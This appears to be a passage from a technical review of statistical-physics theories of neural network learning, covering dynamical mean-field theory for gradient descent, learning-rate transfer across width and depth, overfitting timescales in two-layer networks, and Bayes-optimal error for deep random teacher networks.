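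For five hidden layers and 1,000 examples, an adaptive-kernel theory has about 2.5 million unknowns, the independent entries of its symmetric kernels. That is about half the number of weights in a network of width 1,000 with 784 inputs, which has about 4.8 million. The scalar ansatz has five unknowns, or one if the widths are equal. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues note that earlier applications of adaptive-kernel theories stopped at two to four hidden layers, and that solving the equations can be as hard as sampling the weights. They propose the scalar theory as the baseline for claims about feature learning, since much of the gap between a finite network and the infinite-width limit may be a change of scale.

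### Deep networks with nearly linear layers

There is one deep nonlinear case in which changes in the kernel's shape can be calculated without solving for P × P matrices. Hanin and Zlokapa (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, used the "shaped" activation function

g(z) = z + ψz³/(3L),

where ψ sets the strength of the nonlinearity. Each layer becomes more nearly linear as the network deepens, but the total effect of L layers stays of order one. With a fixed tanh activation, by contrast, the signal shrinks towards zero as it passes through more and more layers.

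The infinite-width kernel follows from a short calculation. If an input has pre-activation variance v in one layer, its variance in the next is v + 2ψv²/L to leading order. Over many layers this becomes a differential equation, and an input that starts with v = |x|²/d ends with v/(1 − 2ψv). The covariance of two inputs changes by the square roots of their two factors, so the kernel is

K_ψ(x, x′) = (x·x′/d) / √[(1 − 2ψ|x|²/d)(1 − 2ψ|x′|²/d)].

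A shaped tanh has ψ = −1, which reduces an initial variance of one to one third. The kernel changes the lengths of inputs but not the angles between them. The network places the data on a sphere for negative ψ, on a plane for ψ = 0 and on a hyperbolic surface for positive ψ.

Hanin and Zlokapa then computed the first-order correction in 1/N, with d, N, L and P all large and P smaller than d. Its strength is proportional to LP/N, as in linear networks. *Gibbs Measures from Deep Shaped Multilayer Perceptrons*, published in February 2026, describes this ratio as setting the critical depth for feature learning. According to Hanin and Zlokapa (2026), the posterior is that of a kernel method if LP/N goes to zero, and that of a data-dependent deformation of the kernel if LP/N stays finite.

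What the deformation does depends on the covariance Σ of the inputs after the change of length. If tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)² goes to zero, the network behaves to this order like a deep linear network on the transformed inputs, so a scalar is enough. For inputs with equal variance in all d directions, the ratio is 1/d. If the variances fall with rank j as j^(−1.5), it stays near 0.18 however large d is. At zero temperature, the correction for such data multiplies each transformed input x_ψ by

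1 + constant × (LP/N) × x_ψᵀΣx_ψ.

Inputs along high-variance directions therefore change by a different factor from the rest, and the average prediction changes. Hanin and Zlokapa derived this form for variances that fall with rank as a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2, and for labels along one of the leading input directions. For an exponent of 1.5 and 1,000 examples, the rank of that direction must be well below 100. Under the same conditions, depth increases the Bayesian evidence at this order. In linear networks with unit prior variance, depth does so for any labels.

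The calculation uses physicists' methods without a full proof, stops at first order, and covers cubic activation functions but not ReLU. It still gives a case that the Wishart ansatz cannot describe exactly, because rescaling the kernel by a scalar would not change the average prediction at zero temperature. Inputs with such a steep spectrum remain strongly correlated as P grows, so they also violate the condition that justifies the Gaussian step for one hidden layer. Image data have steep spectra too, but in the experiments at width 200 any such shift in the average prediction was too small to noticeably affect the agreement, except perhaps in the deep, heavily loaded networks where the error suddenly dropped.

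## Correlation and response functions for gradient descent from random weights

Dynamical mean-field theory can describe ordinary gradient descent from random weights, whereas the rescaled kernels describe only noisy training at equilibrium, and the mode equations for deep linear networks need initial weights that are small or already aligned with the teacher. Physicists developed the theory for spin glasses. It reduces a large network in training to a random process for one typical neuron.

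Two functions describe how training depends on its history. The correlation function C(t, t′) is the product of a neuron's values at steps t and t′, averaged over neurons. The response function G(t, t′) is the average change in a neuron's value at step t per unit of a small perturbation at an earlier step t′. Overlaps such as R and Q compare two weight vectors at a single time, which is not enough to describe training that reuses the same examples or passes signals back and forth through the same random weights.

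### Memory from repeated examples

A single linear unit shows how this happens. Let v = u − w be the difference between teacher and student, with entries of variance one at the start, and let Δ_μ = x_μ·v/√d be the student's error on training example μ. Labels are noiseless. One step of full-batch gradient descent is

v(t + 1) = v(t) − η(√d/P) Σ_μ Δ_μ(t) x_μ.

After the first step, the error on example μ is

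Δ_μ(1) = x_μ·v(0)/√d − (η/P) Σ_ν Δ_ν(0) x_ν·x_μ.

In the sum, the term with ν = μ stands out because x_μ·x_μ is close to d. It equals −(ηd/P)Δ_μ(0). Everything else has the same statistics as for an example that the student has never seen. For a typical training example, therefore,

Δ(1) = n(1) − (ηd/P) Δ(0),

where n is Gaussian noise whose covariance between two steps is C_v(t, t′) = v(t)·v(t′)/d. The second term is the memory term. Its coefficient is a response function, and it vanishes when P is much larger than d.

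A typical entry of v obeys a similar equation, v(1) = (1 − η)v(0) − ηm(0), where the noise m(0) has variance d/P because the sample is finite. With P = d and η = 1/2, this gives C_v(1, 1) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and C_v(1, 0) = 1/2. The mean squared error on the training examples is then 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/4, half the error on fresh inputs. The table continues the calculation and compares the results with those from training on a fresh batch of d examples at every step.

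| Steps | Same examples: squared error on them | Same examples: squared error on fresh inputs | Fresh batches: squared error on fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 0.313 | 0.125 |

The first step is equally good in both cases because every example is new. From the second step on, the student's error on each example it has already seen includes a contribution from its earlier errors on that example, and the gap between training and generalisation error grows.

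Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, derive such equations by adding one input dimension, and then one training example, to a system that is already large. Each addition disturbs every existing variable by only about 1/√d, but the disturbances add up and feed back to it. This feedback becomes the memory term, and the effect that the undisturbed system would have had on the addition becomes the noise. For gradient flow on linear regression, the response of v to a push depends only on the time since the push. If P is smaller than d, the response settles at 1 − P/d, the share of directions that full-batch training leaves unchanged.

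### Memory from random weights

Initial weights produce memory in the same way, even if every example is new. Let W be the random matrix between hidden layers ℓ and ℓ + 1 of a linear network. Let h_ℓ be the vector of signals that reaches layer ℓ in the forward pass, and b_ℓ the vector that reaches it in the backward pass, which computes how each unit affects the output.

In the first backward pass, b_ℓ(0) = Wᵀb_(ℓ+1)(0)/√N, which looks like pure noise. The gradient step then changes the weights below layer ℓ along b_ℓ(0), so the next forward signal h_ℓ(1) contains κb_ℓ(0) for some number κ. That signal passes through W again, and the result contains

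κWWᵀb_(ℓ+1)(0)/N.

Because the diagonal entries of WWᵀ/N are close to one, each unit in layer ℓ + 1 receives κ times its own earlier backward signal, plus noise from the off-diagonal entries. The response function κ measures how much h_ℓ(1) changes when b_ℓ(0) is perturbed. Drawing a new W at every step would remove this dependence on the earlier signal, but it would also discard the trained weights.

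### The deep linear theory

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, combined both kinds of memory in a theory for any depth, with P, N and d growing in proportion and the number of training steps fixed. Their student has L hidden layers and one output,

f(x) = (√d/(γ₀N)) a·(W_L/√N)⋯(W₂/√N)(W₁/√d)x,

and all its weights start as independent standard normal numbers. (The formula at the start of their paper omits the factor √d, but their later equations include it.) The raw learning rate is Nγ₀²η, and the teacher is linear with optional label noise. The constant γ₀ sets how rich the training is. Keeping it fixed as N grows gives mean-field parameterisation. Making it proportional to √(d/N) gives standard parameterisation, which Bordelon and Pehlevan call NTK parameterisation.

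In a linear network, the gradient depends on the training set only through one vector,

h₀(t) = (√d/P) Σ_μ Δ_μ(t) x_μ.

This vector passes forward through the layers as h₁, h₂ and so on, while the output weights a = b_L pass backward as b_(L−1) and so on. The theory therefore needs two signals per neuron however many examples there are. For a neuron in a middle layer they obey

h_ℓ(t) = n_ℓ(t) + Σ [G_(ℓ−1)(t, t′) + ηγ₀C_(ℓ−1)(t, t′)] b_ℓ(t′)

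b_ℓ(t) = ñ_ℓ(t) + Σ [G̃_(ℓ+1)(t, t′) + ηγ₀C̃_(ℓ+1)(t, t′)] h_ℓ(t′).

Quantities with a tilde belong to the backward pass. The sums run over earlier steps t′, though at finite N/d the forward response also has a part at t′ = t. The noise n_ℓ has covariance C_(ℓ−1), and ñ_ℓ has covariance C̃_(ℓ+1). The noise comes from the initial weights, the response terms from earlier passes through those same weights, and the terms with ηγ₀ from gradient descent's updates to them.

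At the input end, a typical entry of the error vector v follows

v(t) = u − m(t) − Σ [G̃₁(t, t′)/γ₀ + ηC̃₁(t, t′)] h₀(t′),

where m has covariance (d/(γ₀²N))C̃₁ and represents the random function that the untrained network computes. The training errors have a memory term with coefficient d/P, as in the single linear unit. The generalisation error is C_v(t, t)/2.

A program can solve these equations one step at a time because each table entry depends only on earlier ones. Bordelon and Pehlevan derive them with a path integral over training histories. They do not need the replica method because gradient descent determines a normalised distribution over histories, without the unknown, data-dependent normalising constant of a Gibbs posterior.

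### Three sources of error

Since v depends linearly on the teacher and on both kinds of noise, its variance splits into three parts. Write G_m(t, s) for the response of v(t) to a push in m(s), and G_n(t, s) for its response to noise in h₀(s). For a teacher whose weights have variance one,

2e(t) = [Σ_s G_m(t, s)]² + (d/(γ₀²N)) Σ_(s,s′) G_m(t, s)G_m(t, s′)C̃₁(s, s′) + (d/P) Σ_(s,s′) G_n(t, s)G_n(t, s′)C_Δ(s, s′).

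The first part is the bias, the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of many students with different initial weights and data sets. The second and third are the variances due to limited width and limited data, respectively. For the single linear unit after one step, the bias and the data variance are each 1/4, so averaging its predictions over many data sets would halve its error.

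Averaging over more copies of the network does not remove every effect of finite size, because the response functions in the bias depend on N/d and P/d. A narrow network still learns more slowly on average.

### Width and the best learning rate

In mean-field parameterisation, wider networks learned faster throughout training in the examples that Bordelon and Pehlevan computed, most of which had four hidden layers. In the equations, this is because increasing the width N shrinks both the variance of the initial random function, which is proportional to d/(γ₀²N), and the width-dependent memory terms that slow learning. The term ηγ₀ that produces feature learning stays the same.

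Standard parameterisation keeps γ₀²N/d fixed, so the initial random function does not shrink as the network widens. But ηγ₀ falls as 1/√N, so at a given learning rate a wider network learns its features more slowly and can take longer to train.

The same difference determines whether the best learning rate for a narrow network is also the best for a wide one. If it is, an engineer can tune the learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. In the computed learning-rate sweeps, the best η was nearly the same for all widths under mean-field parameterisation, but increased with width under standard parameterisation.

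The size of the shift can be estimated for very rich training. To fit a teacher of fixed size, the product of the L + 1 layers must grow to about γ₀, so each layer grows to about γ₀^(1/(L+1)). The kernel scales as the square of the product of L layers, and the largest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the kernel, so it scales as γ₀^(−2L/(L+1)). This limit does not depend on width if γ₀ is fixed, but it grows as (N/d)^(L/(L+1)) if γ₀ is proportional to √(d/N). In the second case, making a network with four hidden layers 16 times wider raises the limit about ninefold. (Bordelon and Pehlevan write the exponent as 1 − 1/L, which agrees if L counts weight matrices.) The shift ends once the network is wide enough to train lazily, because its kernel then stays near its initial value.

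The singular values of the weight matrices give another view of the transfer. Every gradient step adds the matrix (ηγ₀/√N) b_(ℓ+1)h_ℓᵀ to a hidden layer. The entries of this matrix are only about 1/√N, but its one nonzero singular value is of order ηγ₀√N, comparable to the largest singular value of the initial random matrix, about 2√N. In their 2026 tutorial, Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore describe trained hidden layers as spiked random matrices, which are random matrices plus a few strong directions. The ratio of spike to random background does not depend on width under mean-field parameterisation, but falls as 1/√N under standard parameterisation.

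### Very deep residual networks

Transfer across depth needs a different architecture, the residual network, in which each layer adds its output, scaled by β, to its input. The factor W_ℓ/√N then becomes I + βW_ℓ/√N. At the start of training, each layer multiplies the average squared length of the signal by 1 + β². With β = 1, the total factor after ten layers is about 1,000. With β = β₀/√L, the total factor approaches exp(β₀²) as the depth L grows, which is 4.8 for β₀ = 1.25.

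Bordelon and Pehlevan tested these two choices. As depth increased, the best learning rate changed by several orders of magnitude with β = 1 but barely changed with β₀ = 1.25. As L goes to infinity under this scaling, the signal becomes a continuous random process in which depth plays the role of time. The equations take more computation to solve than those for an ordinary network, because the signals in different layers remain correlated and each pair of layers needs its own response functions.

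In the plots, the simulated networks follow the predicted curves for the loss during training and for the learning-rate sweeps, but no numerical measure of the agreement is reported. Increasing γ₀ speeds up the training of residual networks without changing the initial slope of the loss. Increasing β₀ changes both the training speed and the initial slope, because it also alters the initial kernel.

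### Limited data and power laws

For full-batch training, the theory reproduces behaviour familiar from single-layer regression. Smaller training sets are easier to fit, and after long training the generalisation error can rise and then fall as P/d increases. Training on fresh batches removes the memory from the data but not the memory from the weights. In this case, smaller batches slow learning but leave no error floor as long as training is stable. Label noise with a constant learning rate would leave an error floor, as it does for a single linear unit.

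Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore also considered input variances that fall as a power of their rank, with a teacher for which the error of lazy training falls as t^(−b). For rich training with b below one, they found

e ∝ t^(−2b/(1+b)).

With b = 1/2, rich training raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.67, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 32 times as long instead of 100 times. For b ≥ 1, rich training does not raise the exponent.

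The gain on hard tasks comes from a kernel that keeps growing. When b is below one, so much of the teacher lies in low-variance directions that the student's weight vector lengthens without limit as the student learns more of them. In a rich network, longer weights mean a larger kernel, which speeds up learning of the remaining directions. Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same exponent with four hidden layers as with one. In their argument, however, kernel growth is a correction at small γ₀. In a balanced network, the kernel grows faster with weight length when there are more layers, so the exponent may depend on depth when training is very rich.

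The equations are only approximate for power-law inputs, because a few input directions account for much of the variance and their fluctuations do not average out. The predictions still became accurate at a width and batch size of about 16.

### Nonlinear networks at infinite width

Linear units keep every process in this theory Gaussian. For nonlinear networks, earlier theories took N to infinity with the data fixed. In 2018, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, and separately Chizat and Bach, studied networks with one hidden layer under mean-field parameterisation. The output is then an average over neurons, and each neuron affects the others only through this average. Instead of listing the neurons, one can therefore follow the density μ of their parameters θ = (a, w), which obeys

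∂μ/∂t = −∇·(μV),

where V(θ) is the velocity that gradient descent gives to a neuron with parameters θ. This is the equation for a fluid whose flow depends on its own density. It describes rich training, but the density lives in d + 1 dimensions. A grid with ten points per axis would need 10¹¹ cells for d = 10, so the equation is practical only when symmetry reduces the number of dimensions.

Describing deeper networks requires kernels instead of a single density. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2022 theory, each neuron again follows a random process with noise and memory, but the noise has a separate value for every training example. Each correlation function therefore compares example μ at step t with example ν at step t′. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, it has 10¹² entries, compared with 10⁶ in the linear theory. The table below gives the computational requirements from their 2025 comparison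 for training over T steps, leaving out constants.

| What is computed | Memory | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Training a finite network | N²L | N²LPT |
| Deep linear theory | LT² | LT³ |
| Deep linear theory, residual network | L²T² | L²T³ |
| Infinite-width theory for a given data set, residual network | L²T²P² | L²T³P³ |

Lazy training avoids this computation because its kernel does not change with time. In rich training, the infinite-width theory soon takes more compute than training the network it describes. It also leaves out effects of order P/N. The linear theory includes these effects and takes less compute because it averages over the data, but its compute grows as T³, which makes long training runs difficult to analyze.

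### Overfitting on a slower time scale

In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) found a way to average over the data for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. The error on each training example is a random function of the student's weights. They replaced these functions with Gaussian random functions that have the same means and covariances, which makes the dynamical equations much simpler.

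Their student averages the outputs of N units with unit-length weight vectors, and all its output weights start at the same value. The teacher depends on a single direction of the input and has a linear part, so the student can find the direction without a log d delay. They let P and d grow together, then make N large while keeping P/(Nd), the number of examples per hidden weight, fixed. Training is full-batch gradient flow.

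When the output weights start at order one, the student first learns the teacher's direction. If the teacher is a single unit of the same kind, two numbers describe this phase: the common output weight a and the overlap R of each unit with the teacher. They obey

da/dt = (P/(Nd)) [h(R) − a h(R²)]

dR/dt = (P/(Nd)) a(1 − R²) [h′(R) − aR h′(R²)],

where h(z) is the average product of two units' activations when their weight vectors have inner product z. The argument R² appears because two units that each have overlap R with the teacher, and are otherwise unrelated, have overlap R² with each other. The solution a = R = 1 is the teacher itself. During this phase, which takes a time of order one, training and generalisation error stay nearly equal apart from the label noise.

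The student has not yet fitted the noise, which requires much larger output weights. To fit random labels, the units must point in many unrelated directions, and the average of N unrelated units with output weight a is only about a/√N in size. The output weights must therefore grow to about √N. This happens only after a time of about N or somewhat longer; the exact scaling is unclear from the numerical solutions. The overlap with the teacher then falls to about 1/√N while the training error goes to zero. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning.

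Unlearning can raise the error substantially. In their example with h(z) = 0.9z + z³/6 and label noise of standard deviation 0.3, an untrained student with zero output has a generalisation error of 0.53. The error is zero at the end of the first phase, but their formulas give a final value between 0.083 and 0.105 after the student has fitted the noise. The lower value is the error due to the nonlinear part of the teacher, and the error of a fixed kernel also levels off there.

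If the output weights start at order √N, the student has enough capacity to fit noise from the beginning. It quickly learns the linear part of the teacher, and its hidden weights then move almost entirely perpendicular to the teacher's direction. It never reaches the low error of the first phase.

For a fixed number of examples per weight, larger networks therefore overfit later, and the best time to stop is at the end of the first phase. The larger networks in this comparison have proportionally more data, so it does not show that adding units to a student delays overfitting when the data set is fixed. Stochastic gradient descent on real two-layer networks with d = 200 and P/(Nd) = 0.3 followed the predicted curves well despite the Gaussian approximation.

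Montanari and Urbani also proved, without the approximation, that for bounded activation functions the gap between generalisation and training error is at most a constant times (1 + t)²/√N. This guarantees that the gap stays small until t is of order N^(1/4). For N = 10,000 that is a time of order 10, whereas the approximate theory predicts that the gap stays small until a time of order 10,000.

### Proofs and finite-size fluctuations

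*A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning* (Panahi, 2026) gives a new proof of the equations of dynamical mean-field theory, which mathematicians had already proved for several kinds of model. The proof covers full-batch training with first-order methods, including momentum, on inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. Panahi adds a small amount of noise to the training procedure and shows that the result has exactly the same distribution as a simpler surrogate process. As the system grows, the added noise vanishes and the surrogate follows the mean-field equations.

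The comparison is exact at finite size, but only for the noisy version of training. Removing the noise would require setting one parameter of the surrogate to the square root of −1. Panahi conjectures that this is valid and uses it to compute corrections for finite systems. The theorem covers randomness from a single data matrix, so it does not directly apply to the random hidden matrices of a deep network.

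In *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, Descours and Lacour (2026) proved that, for one hidden layer at large N, outputs, losses and other smooth functions of the neuron density vary between training runs, with Gaussian fluctuations of order 1/√N around their infinite-width values. The variance has one part from the random initial weights and another that accumulates during training, in proportion to the squared learning rate and the average of 1/(batch size). The theorem keeps the number of inputs fixed as N grows, so it does not apply when P, N and d grow together.

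## The lowest error reachable when the teacher is a deep nonlinear network

The Bayes-optimal error is the lowest average squared error that any method can reach on the same data. Comparing it with the error that dynamical mean-field theory predicts for gradient descent shows whether another algorithm could do better. For a random teacher whose width N is proportional to the input dimension d, the best learner does no better than a suitable linear model when the number of examples P is of order d. It can identify the teacher's individual hidden units once P is of order d², which is comparable to the number of weights.

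### Splitting the teacher by degree

Take a teacher with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ g(wᵢ·x/√d),

with standard normal hidden weights and output weights of mean square one. For Gaussian inputs, each pre-activation h is close to standard normal. Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated with one another under that distribution, so it is natural to expand the activation function in them:

g(h) = μ₀ + μ₁h + (μ₂/2)(h² − 1) + (μ₃/6)(h³ − 3h) + …

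The coefficient μ_ℓ is the average of the product of g(h) and the polynomial of degree ℓ. The term of degree ℓ contributes μ_ℓ²/ℓ! to the average of g(h)². The constant μ₀ only shifts the output, so we can ignore it. After summing over the hidden units, the linear part of the teacher has d coefficients and the quadratic part is a symmetric d × d matrix. The part of degree ℓ has about d^ℓ/ℓ! coefficients, like the component of degree ℓ of a kernel.

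The activation function determines how much of the teacher's variance each part carries. These shares are for output weights that average zero.

| Activation | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic and higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| tanh(2z) | 84% | 0 | 16% |
| erf(z/√2) | 95.5% | 0 | 4.5% |

### Why a linear model is enough when P is of order d

When the number of examples P is of order d, there are enough to estimate the d linear coefficients but far too few to estimate the matrix of quadratic coefficients. Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023), in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, conjectured that the output then behaves like a linear function plus Gaussian noise, for teachers of any fixed depth. Camilli and colleagues have since proved this reduction to linear models. Well-tuned ridge regression and kernel methods are therefore optimal in this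 regime.

The error follows from a quadratic equation. Let V be the variance of everything in the teacher beyond the linear part, and let ν = (σ² + V)/μ₁² be the ratio of effective noise to linear signal. The learner recovers a fraction q of the linear part, where q is the smaller solution of

q² − (1 + ν + P/d)q + P/d = 0,

and the squared error is μ₁²(1 − q) + V. For a noiseless tanh(2z) teacher, this is 46% of the teacher's variance at P = d and 18% at P = 10d. It cannot fall below 16%, the share of the cubic and higher parts.

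The lowest error a linear model can reach rises with the teacher's depth. If tanh(2z) is rescaled to have mean square one, each extra layer multiplies the linear share of the teacher's variance by 0.84. The best linear model then leaves 16% of the variance unexplained for one hidden layer, 30% for two and 41% for three.

Cui and colleagues also studied P of order d² and found evidence that the error of neural networks vanishes there, while kernel methods learn only a quadratic approximation to the teacher. The teacher's cubic part has too many coefficients to estimate individually from that many examples, but they all depend on the same Nd hidden weights, so a learner that finds those weights also obtains the cubic and higher parts.

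### Quadratic activations hide the individual units

The quadratic part can be studied on its own by choosing g(z) = z². Maillard and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, derived a closed formula for the Bayes-optimal error in this case, the first such formula for a width proportional to d and P of order d². If all output weights are one and W is the N × d matrix of hidden weights, the teacher computes

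f(x) = xᵀSx, with S = WᵀW/(d√N).

The output is quadratic in x but linear in S, so learning the teacher means estimating a random matrix from P linear measurements.

Multiplying W by any N × N rotation matrix leaves S unchanged. Gaussian weights are equally probable before and after the rotation, so the rotated versions remain equally probable given the data. The student can learn S perfectly, but its hidden units are arbitrary mixtures of the teacher's, with an average overlap of zero. The rotations account for about N²/2 of the Nd weights, so 0.375d² numbers remain to be determined when N = d/2.

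A cubic part removes this freedom, because a sum of cubes (wᵢ·x)³ changes when the units are rotated into one another. With an ordinary activation function, a student can therefore identify the teacher's units given enough data. This is specialisation, as in narrow networks, except that here the number of units grows with d.

### From all the weights to a few overlaps

Barbier and colleagues developed a theory that covers both the quadratic matrix and specialisation. They first showed that the student's output weights can be fixed at the teacher's values. The student has only N output weights, compared with order d² examples, so learning them changes the error negligibly.

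Their main assumption is that on a fresh input, the outputs of the teacher and of several draws from the posterior are jointly Gaussian. The error then depends only on the covariance of these outputs. With Rᵢⱼ for the overlap of student unit i with teacher unit j, the covariance of student and teacher is

Σ_ℓ (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!) R_ℓ, with R_ℓ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼRᵢⱼ^ℓ.

This infinite list reduces to a manageable one because most overlaps are small. A student unit can have an overlap of order one with at most one teacher unit, and the remaining overlaps, about N² of them, are of order 1/√d. Their squares together contribute order one to R₂, but their cubes contribute at most order 1/√d to R₃, so only matched pairs of units matter from the cubic part onwards. The linear part needs no order parameter because order d² examples determine it completely.

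This leaves R₂, which measures how well the student has learned the quadratic matrix, and a function R(a), the overlap between matched units that have output weight a. For output weights that average zero, the Bayes-optimal error e satisfies

2e = (μ₂²/2)(1 − R₂) + Σ_(ℓ≥3) (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!)(1 − ⟨a²R(a)^ℓ⟩),

where the angle brackets average over output weights.

To find the overlaps, Barbier and colleagues use the replica method, which balances two effects: larger overlaps fit the labels better, but fewer weight matrices have them. For an activation without a quadratic part, equal output weights and Gaussian hidden weights, their formula reduces to maximising

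−(P/2) log[σ² + G(1) − G(R)] + (Nd/2)[R + log(1 − R)]

over a single overlap R, with G(R) = Σ_(ℓ≥3) μ_ℓ²R^ℓ/ℓ!. The first term measures the fit and the second counts the weight matrices. Near R = 0 the fit improves only as R³, while the count falls as R². Zero overlap is therefore always a local maximum, and the student can specialise only by a jump.

For erf units, G(R) = (2/π) arcsin(R/2) − R/π, so the jump is easy to locate. With noise variance 0.001, R jumps from 0 to 0.91 at 1.28 examples per weight, and e falls from 0.0075 to 0.002. Raising the variance to 0.01 moves the jump to 2.3 examples per weight. As the noise vanishes, the jump approaches one example per weight, the same value at which the Bayes-optimal error reaches zero in narrow networks.

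The count is harder when the activation has a quadratic part, because fixing R₂ constrains fourth powers of the weights. Barbier and colleagues treat the quadratic matrix as the unknown. They replace its exact distribution given R(a) with a simpler one that keeps its Wishart-like structure and has the correct second moment. The count then becomes the problem of recovering a random matrix from a noisy copy. Physicists can solve this problem with the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber integral, an average over all rotations of one matrix relative to another.

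### What is proved and what is assumed

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Fixing the output weights does not change the leading-order error | Proved for discrete output weights; a similar argument covers continuous ones |
| Outputs on a fresh input are jointly Gaussian | Assumed, and checked in simulations |
| Only matched pairs matter from the cubic part onwards | Assumed, and consistent with sampled overlaps |
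| The overlaps stop fluctuating for large d | Known for a wide class of Bayes-optimal problems |
| The replica limit gives the correct average | Standard in physics, but not rigorous |
| A simpler distribution can replace that of the quadratic matrix | An approximation of unknown accuracy |

Barbier and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption by sampling ReLU networks with d = 300 and P/d² = 3. They compared the moment-generating function of the teacher's and student's outputs with the Gaussian prediction, and the relative difference averaged 1.5%.

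They conjecture that the theory is exact for networks with one hidden layer whose activation has no quadratic part. For activations that also lack a linear part, and with equal output weights, they give a partial proof that derives the formula by continuously transforming the network into a simpler solvable model. The proof assumes that the outputs are Gaussian and that the overlaps do not fluctuate.

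Replacing the matrix distribution is less well justified. For a purely quadratic activation with Gaussian weights, a rigorous result shows that the overlap between individual units must be zero. But when N is smaller than d, solving Barbier and colleagues' equations numerically gives a positive overlap. The two solutions differ by at most about 1% in free entropy, the quantity that the theory maximises, so numerical error in the matrix integrals could explain the disagreement. In some sampling runs, R₂ also settled about 1% away from the prediction.

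### Restrictions for deeper networks

With more layers, the student can learn products of weight matrices without learning the matrices themselves. With two hidden layers, for example, the linear part of the first activation gives rise to the product W₂W₁, which needs its own overlap. The number of such products grows rapidly with depth, so Barbier and colleagues restrict the activation function.

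| Hidden layers | Parts the activation must lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, once the constant is removed | ReLU, tanh |
| 2 | Constant and quadratic | tanh |
| 3 or more | Constant, linear and quadratic | tanh with its linear part subtracted |

The last row excludes every standard activation function. These restrictions keep the calculation manageable and do not reflect a known limit of the method.

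They do make the theory for three or more layers simple. With equal output weights and activations of mean square one, a student with overlap R_ℓ in layer ℓ reproduces a fraction

G(R_L G(R_(L−1) ⋯ G(R₁)))

of the teacher's variance. The purely cubic activation (z³ − 3z)/√6, for which G(R) = R³, shows how errors accumulate. If every layer has an overlap of 0.9, the student reproduces 73% of the variance with one hidden layer, 28% with two and 1.6% with three.

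### The universal phase and specialisation

With few examples per weight, the Bayes-optimal student learns the linear part of the teacher and as much of the matrix defining its quadratic part as the data allow. The cubic and higher parts act as noise. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase because the error is the same for Gaussian hidden weights as for weights of ±1. If the teacher has a quadratic part, the student still does better than kernel regression because it uses the known distribution of the matrix's eigenvalues, whereas kernel regression treats the d²/2 entries as unrelated unknowns. Without a quadratic part, the error stays constant throughout this phase.

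For weights of ±1, the universal phase must end, because each weight carries at most log 2 of information and the universal solution would eventually require the data to supply more than that.

Specialisation begins when P/d² passes a threshold. The values below are for N = d/2, so with one hidden layer, P/d² = 0.5 means one example per weight.

| Teacher | Noise variance | Equal output weights | Output weights ±1 | Gaussian output weights |
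|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, ReLU | 0.0001 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One hidden layer, quadratic plus cubic polynomial | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Two hidden layers, tanh (second layer) | 0.2 | about 2.8 | not given | about 2.8 |

Units with large output weights specialise first because they have a stronger effect on the labels. Barbier and colleagues illustrate this with a tanh teacher whose output weights take the four values ±1.34 and ±0.45. The weak units specialise only near P/d² = 5. Their transition lowers the error much less than that of the strong units, since they carry only a tenth of the variance. Gaussian output weights turn these separate transitions into a continuous sequence.

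With two hidden layers, the first layer specialises before the second. Even if all the actual output weights are equal, each first-layer unit connects to the output through many random second-layer weights, so the effective output weights vary like Gaussian numbers. Some first-layer units therefore specialise early. The second layer cannot specialise until the first has, because the second layer's overlap enters the covariance only multiplied by a function of the first layer's overlap. If the output weights are equal, the second layer and the product W₂W₁ are then learned together in an abrupt transition. If they are Gaussian, the transition is gradual.

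With three or more layers, the restricted activation functions mean that the network can learn only by specialising. All layers specialise at the same threshold, but beyond it the overlaps are largest in the layer nearest the input. Barbier and colleagues calculated the thresholds for up to five hidden layers and found that deeper teachers require more examples per layer.

### Comparison with sampled networks

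In their main tests, Barbier and colleagues drew weights from the posterior using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates physical motion, and started the sampler at the teacher's weights. This shows whether the specialised state exists and what error it has, but not whether a student could find it. They then halved the squared error of a single draw, which gives the Bayes-optimal error, as it did for a single linear unit.

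With d = 150, N = 75 and Gaussian output weights, the sampled errors followed the predicted curves for both ReLU and tanh(2z). On the same data, the sampled network had a lower error than a random feature model, which has fixed random hidden weights and trains only its output weights. This was true even though the random feature model had 33,750 hidden units, about three times the number of weights in the sampled network, and its weight decay was tuned by cross-validation. At d = 200, the measured overlaps R(a) also matched the theory, including the order in which units specialised. The evidence for three hidden layers is weaker. The sampler did not move at larger sizes in some cases, so those runs had to use d = 30.

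If the activation has no quadratic part, the theory also extends to correlated inputs and predicts that only their covariance matters. Barbier and colleagues tested this on MNIST images reduced to 144 pixels and labelled by a random tanh teacher. The 60,000 training images allow P/d² up to 2.9. The theory matched the sampled error except at small P/d², where a few directions with very large variance probably caused the discrepancy. Because the labels came from the random teacher, the test does not cover digit recognition.

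### Algorithms that stop at the universal error

All of these tests started from the teacher's weights. When started from random weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo quickly reached the universal error and plateaued there, even when the specialised state was much more probable. Because the theory is static, it predicts the error at the plateau but not how long training stays there.

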